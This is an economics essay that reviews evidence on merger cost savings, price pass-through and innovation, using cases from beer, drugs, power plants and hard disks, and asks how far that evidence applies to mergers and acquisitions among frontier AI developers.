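A company normally cuts its price when its marginal cost falls. *Should We Expect Merger Synergies To Be Passed Through to Consumers?* (Leccese, Sweeting and Tao, 2024), which builds on work by the economist Joseph Harrington, explains why a merged company might not. Its rivals can see its prices but not its costs. If it cuts its price, they will infer that its costs have fallen and that its price will stay low, and they will cut their own prices in response. The merged company may therefore earn more by pricing as if its costs had not fallen.

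In their example, three companies each have a marginal cost of 4. Two charge 9.03 and the third charges 13.01. The first two then merge. If the merger saves nothing, their price rises to 10.33 and the rival's to 13.69. If it cuts their marginal cost to 2.27, and everyone knows this, prices stay the same as before the merger.

Now suppose that the cost does fall to 2.27 but the rival can't tell. The merged company has two options:

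- It can keep charging 10.33, as if it had saved nothing. The rival stays at 13.69, and the merged company earns 0.211 more in every period than it would if everyone knew about the saving.
- It can choose the price that is most profitable right now. It earns 0.265 more for one period. Then the rival works out what has happened and cuts its price, and the extra profit disappears.

In this example, cutting the price raises the company's profit by 0.054 once and lowers it by 0.211 in every later period. Hiding the saving is therefore more profitable as long as the company values a dollar of profit in the next period at more than about 21 cents today. Although the merger has cut the marginal cost by 43%, customers pay 14% more than they did before.

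The rival here sets its best price given what it believes about the merged company's costs, without the coordination seen in the beer and medicine cases.

The incentive depends on how strongly rivals would respond to a price cut. Small competitors that already sell close to cost have little room to cut prices, so the merged company has less reason to fear their reaction. Leccese and his co-authors simulated thousands of markets and found that hiding a saving was always easier when fewer companies owned the competing products, and generally harder when the merging companies were the largest in the market.

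They also applied the model to American beer. In a typical regional market, Miller and Coors would have needed to cut their marginal costs by about 9% to keep prices from rising under ordinary competition. That is several times the average saving at power plants. Even a saving of nearly 17% might not have helped drinkers, because if rivals had thought it might be as small as 1%, MillerCoors could have profitably hidden its true size and charged 4.6% more than before the merger.

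All of this shows only that companies can have a motive to hide savings, not that any company has done so. In the Philippines, Pfizer's prices fell, which is the opposite of what the model predicts for a company hiding its savings. The theory also assumes that rivals can't learn about costs in other ways, such as from suppliers or former employees. Leccese and colleagues argue that a moderate chance of discovery would not change the result much. They also cite research outside mergers, including Muehlegger and Sweeney (2019), suggesting that companies pass on very little of a cost reduction that their competitors don't share.

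### Were the savings overstated?

The best-known sceptical review is *The Dichotomous Treatment of Efficiencies in Horizontal Mergers* (2020), by Nancy Rose and Jonathan Sallet, two former officials in the Department of Justice's antitrust division. They concluded that economic research casts doubt on the assumption that mergers between competitors usually bring substantial savings. They mainly criticised the antitrust agencies. Officials investigate only a small fraction of proposed mergers in depth and have no detailed information about savings from the rest. Rose and Sallet argue that the agencies set their concentration thresholds too leniently, as if every merger deserved a "standard efficiency credit", much like a standard deduction on a tax return.

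Leccese and his co-authors read the research differently. They cite eight studies suggesting that mergers do reduce costs, with Blonigen and Pierce as an exception, and think the problem may lie in what companies do with the savings. The power plant results and, less clearly, the Spanish ones support their reading. But an agency would still be wrong to credit every merger with savings, because savings vary so much between industries.

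Neither side is really testing whether companies exaggerate, because most of these studies never compare the promised figure with the result. The 2% gain at power plants, for example, may have been more or less than the buyers expected. The comparison is also hard to make, because companies tend to announce a total for the whole business, which may include head-office jobs and other fixed costs, while economists usually measure productivity or marginal cost.

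The GSK-Pfizer case allows a rough comparison of predicted and actual savings. The companies predicted that within three years they would be saving about £500 million a year, which the 2025 draft puts at 5% to 10% of revenue. Bokhari and his co-authors call the savings they found broadly consistent with this. That is generous, because Pfizer saved nearly 6% of its revenue from these medicines but GSK had no clear saving, so together they saved between 3% and 4%. However, the draft's data end little more than a year after the merger and cover one type of medicine in one country, and its method can't detect savings in fixed costs.

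Bernile and Bauguess (2011, cited in Leccese et al.) provide a more direct test. Among US public companies, the savings and other gains claimed before a merger were uncorrelated with later changes in performance, after controlling for company characteristics. The claims could still have been accurate on average, but they didn't help predict which deals would turn out better. This suggests that even the companies themselves often don't know what a merger will save.

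The claim that companies overstate savings is plausible but poorly tested. Jorge Padilla, an economist at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, wants authorities to take verifiable savings seriously, but even he accepts in *When and how to rescue efficiencies from oblivion in horizontal merger control?* (2026) that many deals fail to deliver. More evidence supports the claim that customers rarely benefit, but that claim is too simple. Concrete buyers paid more despite a 6% gain in productivity, while some beer drinkers and Pfizer's customers seem to have received part of the savings. A merger can produce all the savings the companies promised and still leave customers no better off if competition weakens enough.

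## How far does this evidence carry over to AI developers?

Economists have studied mergers in groceries, beer, medicines, power plants and many other industries, but none of these studies covers a merger between two frontier AI developers. How far the findings apply to AI depends on which mergers economists are able to study and how an AI merger would differ from them.

### Which mergers end up in the studies

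Bhattacharya and colleagues point out in their 2023 draft that a merger reaches a retrospective only if the companies propose it, the agencies allow it or fail to stop it, and a researcher chooses to study it. Their supermarket study removed only the last of these filters, so the mergers most likely to do harm are probably still missing.

The mergers that went through raised market concentration fairly little. In the draft, the merging companies had a combined 20% or so of sales on average, and the average merger added 140 points to the HHI. Even the beer mergers in the sample added only about 530 points. A merger of two AI labs with 25% of the market each would add 1,250.

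If the draft's estimate of half a percentage point for each extra 100 points held for much larger mergers, the AI merger would raise prices by five or six percentage points more than the average grocery merger. But most of the mergers in the data were far smaller, so I trust the direction of this estimate more than its size.

### Why the riskiest mergers may save the least

Another problem is that companies choose which mergers to propose. A merger can raise profits by increasing market power or by cutting costs, so companies will want one that would add a lot of market power even if it saves little, but will pursue one that would add almost none only if the savings are large.

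Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026), in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely*, turn this into a simple model. *M* is what the merger adds to profit through market power, and *C* is what it adds through cost savings. The companies propose the merger if

*M* + *C* ≥ *K*

where *K* is a hurdle that reflects legal fees, negotiations and the other costs of merging. Suppose that *M* and *C* are unrelated across all the mergers companies might consider, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Set *K* at 1. A merger with no gain in market power then needs a saving of at least 1, and only 16% of such mergers offer that much. Those that do have an average saving of 1.53.

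| Market-power gain (*M*) | Smallest saving the companies will accept | Share of such mergers proposed | Average saving among those proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2 | −1 | 84% | 0.29 |

In the bottom row, the companies will go ahead even if the merger makes them somewhat less efficient. The last column comes from the formula for the average of a bell curve after removing everything below a cut-off:

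average *C* = φ(*K* − *M*) ÷ [1 − Φ(*K* − *M*)]

Here φ is the height of the curve at the cut-off and Φ is the share of the curve below the cut-off. For *M* = 0, this is 0.242 ÷ 0.159, or 1.53.

So savings and market power can be unrelated among potential mergers and still be negatively related among proposed ones, even if nobody exaggerates or makes a mistake. Metcalfe and colleagues show that this result doesn't depend on assuming a bell curve, and that it can hold even if potential mergers with more market power tend to have larger savings. This weakens the case for the "standard efficiency credit" that Rose and Sallet criticised, since a uniform credit would be too generous to the mergers that raise the most concern.

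Metcalfe and colleagues also warn that making all mergers more costly can strengthen the negative relationship. With *K* at 2, the averages in the table become 2.37, 1.53 and 0.80. The gap between the top and bottom rows widens, but the expected saving is also higher in every row. Their warning is about costs that fall on every merger alike, such as paperwork and delay, and a rule aimed at mergers with a large *M* would work differently.

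### Could frontier AI be an exception?

Companies rarely know in advance what a merger will bring. According to Metcalfe and colleagues, this uncertainty doesn't change the pattern if it is equally large for every merger. But the pattern can weaken or even reverse if some mergers are much more uncertain than others and profits are *convex*, meaning that a good surprise raises profit more than an equally large bad surprise lowers it.

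Suppose that combining two research teams is equally likely to improve a lab's next model or to set it back by the same amount. If the improvement would earn $10 billion and the setback would cost $2 billion, the gamble is worth $4 billion on average, even though the expected change in the model is zero. Companies would accept smaller expected savings from a merger that offered a gamble like this.

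Frontier AI may well have convex profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public includes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. If that is right, being first is worth far more than coming close. The uncertainty also differs between deals. The savings from buying a data-centre operator are probably much easier to predict than those from joining two research labs.

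But convex profits reverse the pattern only if the more uncertain mergers have less market power. Suppose the uncertainty is worth 2 units of profit to the companies. They then go ahead with an uncertain merger with *M* = 0 if its saving is above −1. Such a merger saves 0.29 on average, less than the 0.80 for a predictable merger with *M* = 1. If the merger with *M* = 1 is uncertain instead, its average saving drops from 0.80 to about 0.06, and the pattern gets stronger.

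A merger of two leading labs would probably bring a large gain in market power and much uncertainty, in which case the caveat gives more reason to doubt the savings. The caveat is more likely to reverse the pattern for speculative purchases of small research companies. This is all theory, though, and the model doesn't predict the average savings from AI mergers.

### What two merging labs could save

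*C* in this model includes any saving that raises profit. But prices respond mainly to savings in marginal cost, and many of the savings an AI merger might offer are in fixed costs.

| Possible saving | Type of cost | Direct effect on prices in the short run |
|---|---|---|
| One training run instead of two | Fixed | None |
| One research staff instead of two | Fixed | None |
| Shared training data | Mostly fixed | None, though the model may improve |
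| Cheaper inference (running the model for customers) | Marginal | Downward |
| Pooled chips | Fixed if the company must pay for them anyway | Depends on whether chips are scarce |

The largest saving from a merger would probably be in training. If two labs that each spend $5 billion on a training run merge and train only one model, they save $5 billion, but the cost of serving customers stays the same. Dropping the second model also takes away an alternative that customers had before the merger.

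Competition authorities usually give little weight to savings in fixed costs, as the European Commission did in the UPS case, but the British guidelines are slightly less strict. According to a passage quoted by the consultancy Econic Partners, some fixed-cost savings may help a company innovate or expand, but savings that come from producing less do not count.

A merged lab could, for example, put the $5 billion into a larger training run. ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a position paper from a trade group for small technology companies, argues that startups that can't afford training need partnerships with larger companies or a buyer. This argument is plausible for startups but much less so for the leading developers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, so it has little need for a merger to pay for its next model.

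Cheaper inference is the saving most likely to reach customers. One lab may know how to serve more requests with each chip, and after a merger it could apply its methods to the other lab's models. The new owners of power plants made a similar gain. A lab might also get those methods without merging, by licensing them or hiring engineers who know them.

### When chips are scarce

Fixed and marginal costs are harder to separate when a lab has more customers than its chips can serve. Answering one more question then uses chip time that the lab could have sold to someone else, and that lost income is part of the marginal cost.

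AI companies have had this problem recently. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use its models through OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents, under their flat-rate plans and moved this use to pay-as-you-go billing (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). The company said it had to manage its capacity.

When chips are scarce, a merger that eliminates a training run can lower prices. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 chips and use 300 for training and 700 to serve customers. If they merge and train one model with 300 chips, they have 1,700 left for customers instead of 1,400, or 21% more. Selling that much extra capacity would normally require lower prices. Pooling chips could also free up capacity if the two labs' customers are busiest at different times of day.

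The merged lab might instead use the chips to train a bigger model, or hold back some capacity because selling more would lower the price of everything it sells. *Antitrust Evaluation of Horizontal Mergers* (Farrell and Shapiro, 2008) notes that a merger may do no harm in the short run if every company already sells all it can produce and the merger doesn't concentrate capacity too much. But where companies sell different products, as AI labs do, Farrell and Shapiro expect almost any merger of competitors to raise prices somewhat unless it also lowers costs.

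I think the chip shortage strengthens the case for an AI merger less than it first appears to. A lab with spare chips can rent them to another lab without merging. Once new data centres end the shortage, a duplicated training run becomes an ordinary fixed cost again, but the loss of competition from the merger remains.

### How much a merger must save to keep prices level

The economist Gregory Werden worked out how far marginal cost has to fall for a merger to leave prices unchanged. The calculation requires two numbers, the margin and the diversion ratio.

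Suppose two similar labs each charge $10 for an amount of use that costs $5 to serve, a margin of 50%. When either lab cuts its price, a fifth of the sales it gains come from the other, a diversion ratio of 20%. After a merger, each extra sale costs their common owner $5 in computing plus an average of $1 in lost profit at the other lab, which is a fifth of its $5 margin. The cost of an extra sale therefore rises from $5 to $6, which is a reason to raise the price.

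To bring that total back down to $5 and keep the price at $10, the merger has to cut the cost of computing by $1.25, or 25% of the original cost. Computing then costs $3.75 and the margin is $6.25. A fifth of that margin is $1.25, which brings the total to $5. Saving only $1 would fall slightly short, because cheaper computing also makes each sale the other lab loses more valuable.

For a merger of two similar companies, the general formula is

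required cut in marginal cost = *m* ÷ (1 − *m*) × *D* ÷ (1 − *D*)

where *m* is the margin and *D* is the diversion ratio. If the margin is 60% instead of 50%, the required cut rises from 25% to 37.5%.

Werden (1996) showed in *A Robust Test for Consumer Welfare Enhancing Mergers* that the formula works for any shape of demand. It also doesn't require an estimate of pass-through, which is how much of a cost change the company would pass on. *Mergers with Differentiated Products* (Valletti and Zenger, 2021) explains that the lost competition acts like an increase in cost and the saving acts like a decrease, so pass-through doesn't matter when the two cancel out.

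These are large savings compared with what the retrospectives found. Power plants used about 2% less fuel after an acquisition, and the estimated cost of Pfizer's cough medicines fell by about 9%. *Upward Pricing Pressure and Critical Loss Analysis* (Farrell and Shapiro, 2010) gives a formula for the price increase after a merger, which assumes for simplicity that demand is linear. With a margin of 50%, a diversion ratio of 20% and no savings, the merged labs would raise prices by 6.25%. A 2% cost saving would reduce the increase only to 5.75%.

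The calculation assumes that the companies' products stay the same, that no new competitor enters and that rivals do not start to coordinate. Coordination would make the outcome worse, as it apparently did in beer, and new competitors would make it better. It also assumes that the two labs are alike. *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers* (Koh 2025) shows that a merger between a large and a small company tends to hurt customers more than a merger between companies of similar size that adds the same amount to the HHI. By the paper's approximation, a merger of companies with 40% and 10% of the market does about 19% more harm than a merger of two companies with 20% each.

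### Margins and switching in AI

Estimates of Anthropic's margin vary widely. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put the gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) cites projections Anthropic had shared with investors, in which the margin rises from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028. The table shows how much marginal cost would have to fall to keep prices level at these and other margins.

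| Margin | Diversion ratio 10% | Diversion ratio 20% | Diversion ratio 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 9% | 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | 17% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 77% | 37% | 84% | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because the required saving is more than the whole marginal cost, which happens whenever the margin and the diversion ratio add up to more than 100%. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a still higher margin, at which even a diversion ratio of 20% would be too much. But margins that leave out different costs aren't comparable, and this one may not be the kind the formula requires.

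A gross margin is only a rough substitute for that number, because it uses the average cost of serving customers, while the formula uses the cost of serving additional ones. If a lab has idle chips that it must pay for anyway, the additional cost is low and the true margin is higher than the gross margin. If its chips are fully booked, the true margin may be lower.

The diversion ratio is harder to pin down. Under Valletti and Zenger's method for converting ratios into market shares, a ratio of 20% corresponds to two companies with about 17% of the market each. For two labs with 25% each, the expected ratio is a third, and at a 50% margin they would have to cut marginal cost by half to keep prices level if they merged.

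Market shares can mislead if some labs are closer competitors than others, so it helps to know where customers go when they leave a lab. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that some companies facing higher bills have been leaving the American labs for Chinese and open-source models. One business customer quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) considered some open-source models "as good without the price tag". If most departing customers choose such models, the diversion ratio between two American labs is low, and a merger between them is less worrying.

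OpenAI's pricing also suggests strong competition from cheaper models. The company introduced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June 2026 and cut its price by 80% five weeks later. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to an OpenAI chart in which, without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, launched at the same price as the model it replaced. Cheap models may be a much weaker alternative for customers who need the best model, so the diversion ratio between leading labs could be low for simple tasks and high for difficult ones.

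To measure diversion between labs, a researcher would need to see how each customer divides its usage and how that changes when one lab raises its price. Customer counts aren't enough, because many customers can use several models at once. Axios, using data from the business-spending company Ramp, reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026. But a company that starts paying for Claude may keep its ChatGPT subscription and use it less.

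### Measuring a merger when prices are falling

Labs usually charge business customers by the *token*, a short piece of text such as part of a word. The average price companies paid per token fell 41% between March and early September 2026, according to Ramp data in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) attributes the price cuts to competition between models.

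When prices are already falling, a harmful merger could easily look beneficial. Suppose two labs had merged in March and cut their prices by 30% by September. If they would otherwise have cut them by 41%, a customer who paid $100 in March would pay $70 instead of $59. The merger would have made the price about 19% higher than it would otherwise have been, even though customers were paying less than before.

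The two usual ways of estimating what prices would have been without a merger both work poorly for AI developers. Other labs make a poor comparison group because there are so few of them, and a merger between two would probably change how the rest set their prices. Projecting the old trend forward, as in the supermarket study, is also risky because AI prices move in jumps. Luna's price was flat from its launch until the 80% cut. If OpenAI had merged with a competitor the day before the cut, an analyst using this method would have attributed the whole cut to the merger.

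Forecasts by people in the industry would not have been a safe substitute. In April, Tangermann expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise prices because computing power was scarce. But *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of tokens fell during the year, even as the cost of renting AI chips rose.

It isn't obvious which price to measure. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), an article about several public price indexes, reports that no single token price covers all use of AI. The average price can fall when customers move to cheaper models, even if no lab changes its prices. According to Morales, the usage allowed under a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at per-token prices. A merged lab could keep its published prices the same but reduce the usage a subscription allows.

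Falling prices also don't prove that market power is weak. Anthropic has projected to investors that its margin will rise to 77%, which, if prices keep falling, would require its costs to fall faster.

### Do better models matter more than prices?

ACT argues against focusing on short-run prices in AI because today's best model may be out of date within months. Companies compete mainly on how quickly they can improve, which depends on their access to data, staff and computing power. A merger that combined these could leave customers better off even if prices rose.

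Economists who study mergers accept part of this argument. Farrell and Shapiro (2010) said that effects on other kinds of competition can be more important than effects on price. Valletti and Zenger show that Werden's threshold also applies to quality, if all customers value an improvement equally. In the example with a $10 price, a 50% margin and a 20% diversion ratio, the merger would have to make the product worth $1.25 more to each customer to make up for the higher price.

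Cost savings large enough to prevent a price rise may be easier to achieve in AI than in groceries. If the cost of running models falls as fast as token prices did in mid-2026, it drops by 25% in a little over three months. A merger would then save enough if it kept a lab about three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But a temporary lead might not be enough, because the loss of competition would outlast it, as in Williamson's argument about timing.

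By the same arithmetic, if merging two research teams set their work back by three months, customers would be worse off by a similar amount, on top of the harm from weaker competition. The argument about quality therefore supports a merger only if the merged lab would improve its models faster than two competing labs would, and price retrospectives contain almost no evidence on that.

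## Do mergers slow research and new products?

Some merger studies examine research and new products instead of prices. They track drug projects, patents, hard disks, groceries and apps before and after a change of owner.

### Two opposing forces

Suppose a lab can develop a new model for $3 billion and expects it to earn $4 billion, half of that from customers who would otherwise have used one rival's products. An independent lab would develop the model because it would gain $1 billion. If the lab has merged with that rival, $2 billion of the earnings only moves from one of the company's products to another. The model then adds $2 billion in earnings but costs $3 billion, so the company cancels it.

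A merger can also encourage research. If the two labs pool their knowledge and cut the development cost to $1.5 billion, the model is once again worth building. It is also worth building at the original cost if the rival would have earned $1.5 billion by copying the new method, because the merged company keeps that money too.

Economists have long argued about whether market power does more to encourage or discourage invention. Joseph Schumpeter stressed that companies invent in the hope of gaining market power. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a company that already has market power gains less from a new product, because the new profits partly replace profits it was already earning.

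More recent theory, reviewed in *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019), also reaches mixed conclusions. In simulations by Federico, Langus and Valletti, mergers usually weakened the incentive to innovate unless they cut costs or spread knowledge. Denicolò and Polo showed that a merger can have the opposite effect if it saves the companies enough duplicate research. A merger's effect on innovation depends mainly on how many customers the companies' new products would take from each other and how much their researchers could learn from each other.

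### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

The most extreme case is a *killer acquisition*, in which a company buys a young firm to end a project that would have competed with its own product.

In a hypothetical example, an established company earns $100 million from a drug. A start-up plans to spend $20 million finishing a similar drug that would earn it $30 million, for a net gain of $10 million. Competition would cut the established company's earnings to $60 million, so it would pay up to $40 million to stop a project worth only $10 million to the start-up. After the purchase, finishing the second drug would still cost $20 million but would raise the company's total earnings by only $10 million, to $110 million, so it drops the project.

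*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) describes the drug company Questcor, which had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and then did not develop it. The FTC later accused Questcor of thwarting a challenge to its monopoly.

The three economists followed 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010 to find out how common this is. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. Two blood-pressure drugs overlap if both block calcium channels, for example, but not if they work by different mechanisms, since doctors might then prescribe them together. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own.

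Acquired drug projects were 23.4% less likely to show any development activity in a given year when the buyer had a competing drug than when it didn't. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at similar rates. The gap was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and in cases where the buyer's patent still had years to run, because buyers have the most profit to protect there.

The economists worked backward from this gap to the share of killer acquisitions. After adjustment, 13.4% of overlapping projects showed activity in a given year, compared with 17.5% of the other purchased projects. Suppose that a fraction *n* of the overlapping purchases were made to kill the project, so that development stopped completely, and that the rest went on at the normal rate. Then

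13.4% = (1 − *n*) × 17.5%

which gives *n* = 23.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all those purchased, so killer acquisitions were 23.4% × 22.7%, or 5.3%, of the total. Using the higher rate of activity at projects that nobody bought, 19.9%, raises the figure to 7.4%. That is 46 to 63 deals a year.

The economists inferred this from averages and did not identify the individual deals. Companies rarely announce that they have ended a project, so the study treats a lack of recorded activity as a sign that a project has ended. The calculation also counts a project as killed if the buyer dropped it only because it duplicated the buyer's own work.

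Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for this pattern. It also held for start-ups with only one drug, so buyers weren't just choosing the best of several projects. Buyers paid no less for overlapping companies, which suggests that these weren't failing firms sold cheaply. The buyers also didn't seem to want the researchers, since only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did produced 30% fewer patents afterward. Purchases of overlapping companies also clustered just below the price at which the buyer would have had to notify the FTC.

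Together, these results are strong evidence that some drug companies buy rivals to shut them down. They also imply that more than nine in ten purchases have some other purpose.

### Research after larger drug mergers

Mergers between established drug companies also seem to reduce research. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared merging companies in Europe with similar ones that had not merged. Patenting and research spending fell substantially at both the merged companies and their competitors. Among competitors, the fall was more than 20% within four years, according to a passage by Haucap and Stiebale quoted in Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*.

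The fall among competitors could mean that they felt less pressure once two rivals had combined. But companies may merge because their field is running out of promising ideas, in which case research would have declined anyway. Matching corrects only for differences that appear in the data, so the study doesn't fully rule this out.

*Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation* (Bonaimé and Wang, 2022) found that drug mergers led to more changes in labelling and manufacturing but no more approvals of new drugs. Counting every kind of improvement equally could have made these results look like a rise in innovation.

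The evidence is less negative outside the drug industry. NERA's *Mergers and Innovation* (2023), a consultancy study published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found no general link between mergers and reduced innovation. Between 2008 and 2020, research spending and patent applications rose along with merger activity. This counts against the claim that mergers always harm research, but it is weak evidence about mergers between close competitors, because most deals involve companies with little overlap. Companies may also do more research and buy more businesses in the same good years.

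### Hard disks: from a dozen makers to three

The hard disk industry is the best-studied example of a high-technology industry in which mergers left very few companies. About a dozen companies made hard disks in the mid-1990s, and only three did twenty years later.

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) models companies' decisions to innovate, merge, enter or quit the industry. Igami and Uetake fitted the model to the industry's history, then simulated what would have happened under different merger rules. In a plain-language account on LSE Blogs, they write that the incentive to innovate rises with the number of competitors but levels off above four or five. A monopolist has little reason to improve its product, while a company with a dozen rivals gains little from getting ahead of any one of them.

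The table shows results from slides that Igami and Uetake (2019) presented before publication.

| Authorities block any merger once this many companies remain | Innovations | Mergers | Companies that quit | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | 45.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 (roughly the actual policy) | 48.8 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 50.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 0.02 |

With no limit on mergers, the industry would have produced about 7% fewer innovations than under the actual policy. A much stricter rule would have added only 3% or 4%, because authorities can block a weak company's sale but can't prevent its bankruptcy. Igami and Uetake concluded that blocking mergers once three companies remain is about right.

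That conclusion may not apply to AI. Hard disks of the same capacity are nearly identical, so when one maker disappears, buyers lose a competing supplier but little variety. AI models differ more from one another, and a merger could also end a distinct line of research.

Bennato and her co-authors examined what happened after the last round of mergers, in 2011 and 2012, when Seagate bought Samsung's disk business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's. The mergers cut the number of makers from five to three. Toshiba, the third remaining maker, took over some desktop-disk production that the European and US authorities had made Western Digital sell. The economists measured research spending, patents, the number of new models and the cost of storage to users, and compared the disk makers with makers of flash memory and solid-state drives.

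Seagate improved on all four measures, while Western Digital's results were mixed. The published version, *Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021), attributes the differences between companies to how strict the authorities' conditions were. Every authority except China's approved Seagate's purchase without conditions.

The study can't show that the merger caused Seagate's improvement. Western Digital's research spending began rising more than a year before its deal, so factors other than the mergers were affecting the industry. The comparison group is also imperfect, since solid-state drives compete with hard disks for some uses. Still, Seagate did more research after buying a competitor, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such mergers always slow innovation.

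### Fewer and more similar products

Mergers can also reduce the range of products on sale. *Product Repositioning by Merging Firms* (Atalay, Sorensen and colleagues, 2023) covers 66 mergers in food and drink. Little changed in the first year, but after four years the merged companies sold 40% fewer products. They cut the acquired companies' products more deeply than the buyers'.

This is far more than the 4.4% fall in national brands that Bhattacharya and his co-authors found. One reason may be that Atalay and his co-authors count every barcode, so dropping the large bottle of a sauce counts as much as dropping a recipe. Another may be that they studied large groups with many products to cut.

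The economists compared the words in product descriptions to measure how similar the remaining products were. Companies were most likely to drop products that were unlike the rest of their range. They were also more likely to add such products, but the cuts had the larger effect. On average, the products in a merged company's range became more alike by 0.13 standard deviations, a small change. When the economists instead treated two products as similar if the same households bought both, the change was not statistically significant.

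Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Consolidating Product Lines via Mergers and Acquisitions*, found a similar pattern in US trademark records from 1983 to 2016. After a merger, buyers discontinued more product lines and started fewer new ones than companies that had made no acquisitions.

The evidence that merged companies narrow their product range is therefore fairly consistent. Whether customers suffer depends on which products are dropped. Losing one of four ketchup sizes matters little to most shoppers, but a business that has built its software around one AI model may have to rewrite and retest that software if a merged lab retires the model.

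### What happens to start-ups that technology giants buy

Google, Facebook and Amazon bought 299 companies between 2008 and 2018, according to *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019), a report by the consultancy Lear for Britain's competition authority. Nearly 60% of them were four years old or younger. Most sold something that complemented the buyer's products, and a minority seem to have been direct competitors.

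Buying a start-up can still remove competition, because the start-up might have grown into a competitor or supplied a product that helped other companies compete with the buyer.

Facebook's purchase of Instagram shows how hard it is to judge, even in hindsight, whether a merger eliminated a future competitor. When the British authority cleared the deal in 2012, Instagram was a photo app with no advertising, and officials saw little sign that it would soon challenge Facebook. By 2018 it had 26 million British users. Some of that growth was a benefit of the merger, because Facebook had contributed computing infrastructure and advertising expertise. But if Instagram would have succeeded alone, the merger eliminated a strong competitor. Argentesi and colleagues could not determine whether Instagram was more likely to have needed Facebook's help or to have succeeded without it.

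Technology giants discontinue many of the products they buy. Gautier, in *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products*, cites a 2023 study by Eisfeld, which found that buyers discontinued 57% of acquired software products under their original name. The figure was 80% when the buyer was one of the five largest technology companies. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, studied 362 more recent purchases and also found that buyers had discontinued a substantial share of the products.

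These figures are much higher than the 5% to 7% of drug deals that Cunningham and her co-authors classed as killer acquisitions, but a closed app is much weaker evidence that an idea has been lost than an abandoned drug project is. A buyer may close a start-up's app and build its features into a product with far more users, which a drug company can't do with a molecule.

The effect on other developers may matter more. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, studied big tech companies' purchases of Android apps between 2015 and 2019 and found that competing apps tended to innovate less after a purchase. This resembles the fall in research among drug companies' competitors, and the evidence has the same weakness, since big tech companies may buy apps in markets where innovation is already slowing.

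### Does the prospect of a sale attract founders?

The main argument for these purchases is that founders and investors take risks partly because they hope to sell, a motive economists call *entry for buyout*. On this view, fewer people would start companies if authorities blocked more sales.

In the invented drug example, suppose the start-up's founders must spend $15 million on the project before a buyer would want it. The project is worth only $10 million to them if they stay independent, so they start only because they expect to sell for $25 million. The established company then drops the project, so patients gain nothing from the extra invention. The argument that the prospect of a buyout encourages useful invention is much stronger when the buyer intends to develop what it buys.

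Cunningham and colleagues add that the prospect of a sale can change which projects founders choose. A company will pay the most to stop a product that closely resembles its own, so founders may imitate existing drugs instead of trying something new. Founders have no such incentive if the buyer has enough bargaining power to pay only what the project was already worth.

The hard-disk simulations include the prospect of a sale as a reason for firms to enter the industry. Removing all limits on mergers more than tripled the number of new entrants, but only from 0.03 to 0.10, and innovation still fell. Hard disks were already a mature industry in 1996, so entry was rare under any rule. The prospect of a sale probably matters more in a young industry such as AI.

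The size of the effect also depends on who else could buy the company. If an authority blocks a sale to the market leader, the founders can still sell to another company or sell shares to the public. They may get a lower price, because other buyers aren't paying to protect a monopoly, but a strict rule for a few leading buyers should discourage far fewer start-ups than a general ban would.

### Which pattern fits a young AI company?

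For a frontier AI developer's purchase of a start-up, the best comparison depends on what the start-up makes.

If the acquired company sells a coding tool or a service that prepares training data, the deal resembles most of those in the Lear report. The buyer will probably combine the product with its own and may improve it. The main danger is that other labs will lose access to the product or get it on worse terms.

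If the start-up trains its own general-purpose models, it overlaps with the buyer much as a competing drug does, but killing the project would be harder. A patent can keep others from making a drug after its owner has abandoned it, but AI researchers can leave and try again elsewhere. Cunningham and her co-authors also cite weaker patent protection and the value of staff as reasons to be cautious about applying their results to technology companies. Part of the benefit from removing a start-up would also go to the other leading labs, which would have paid nothing.

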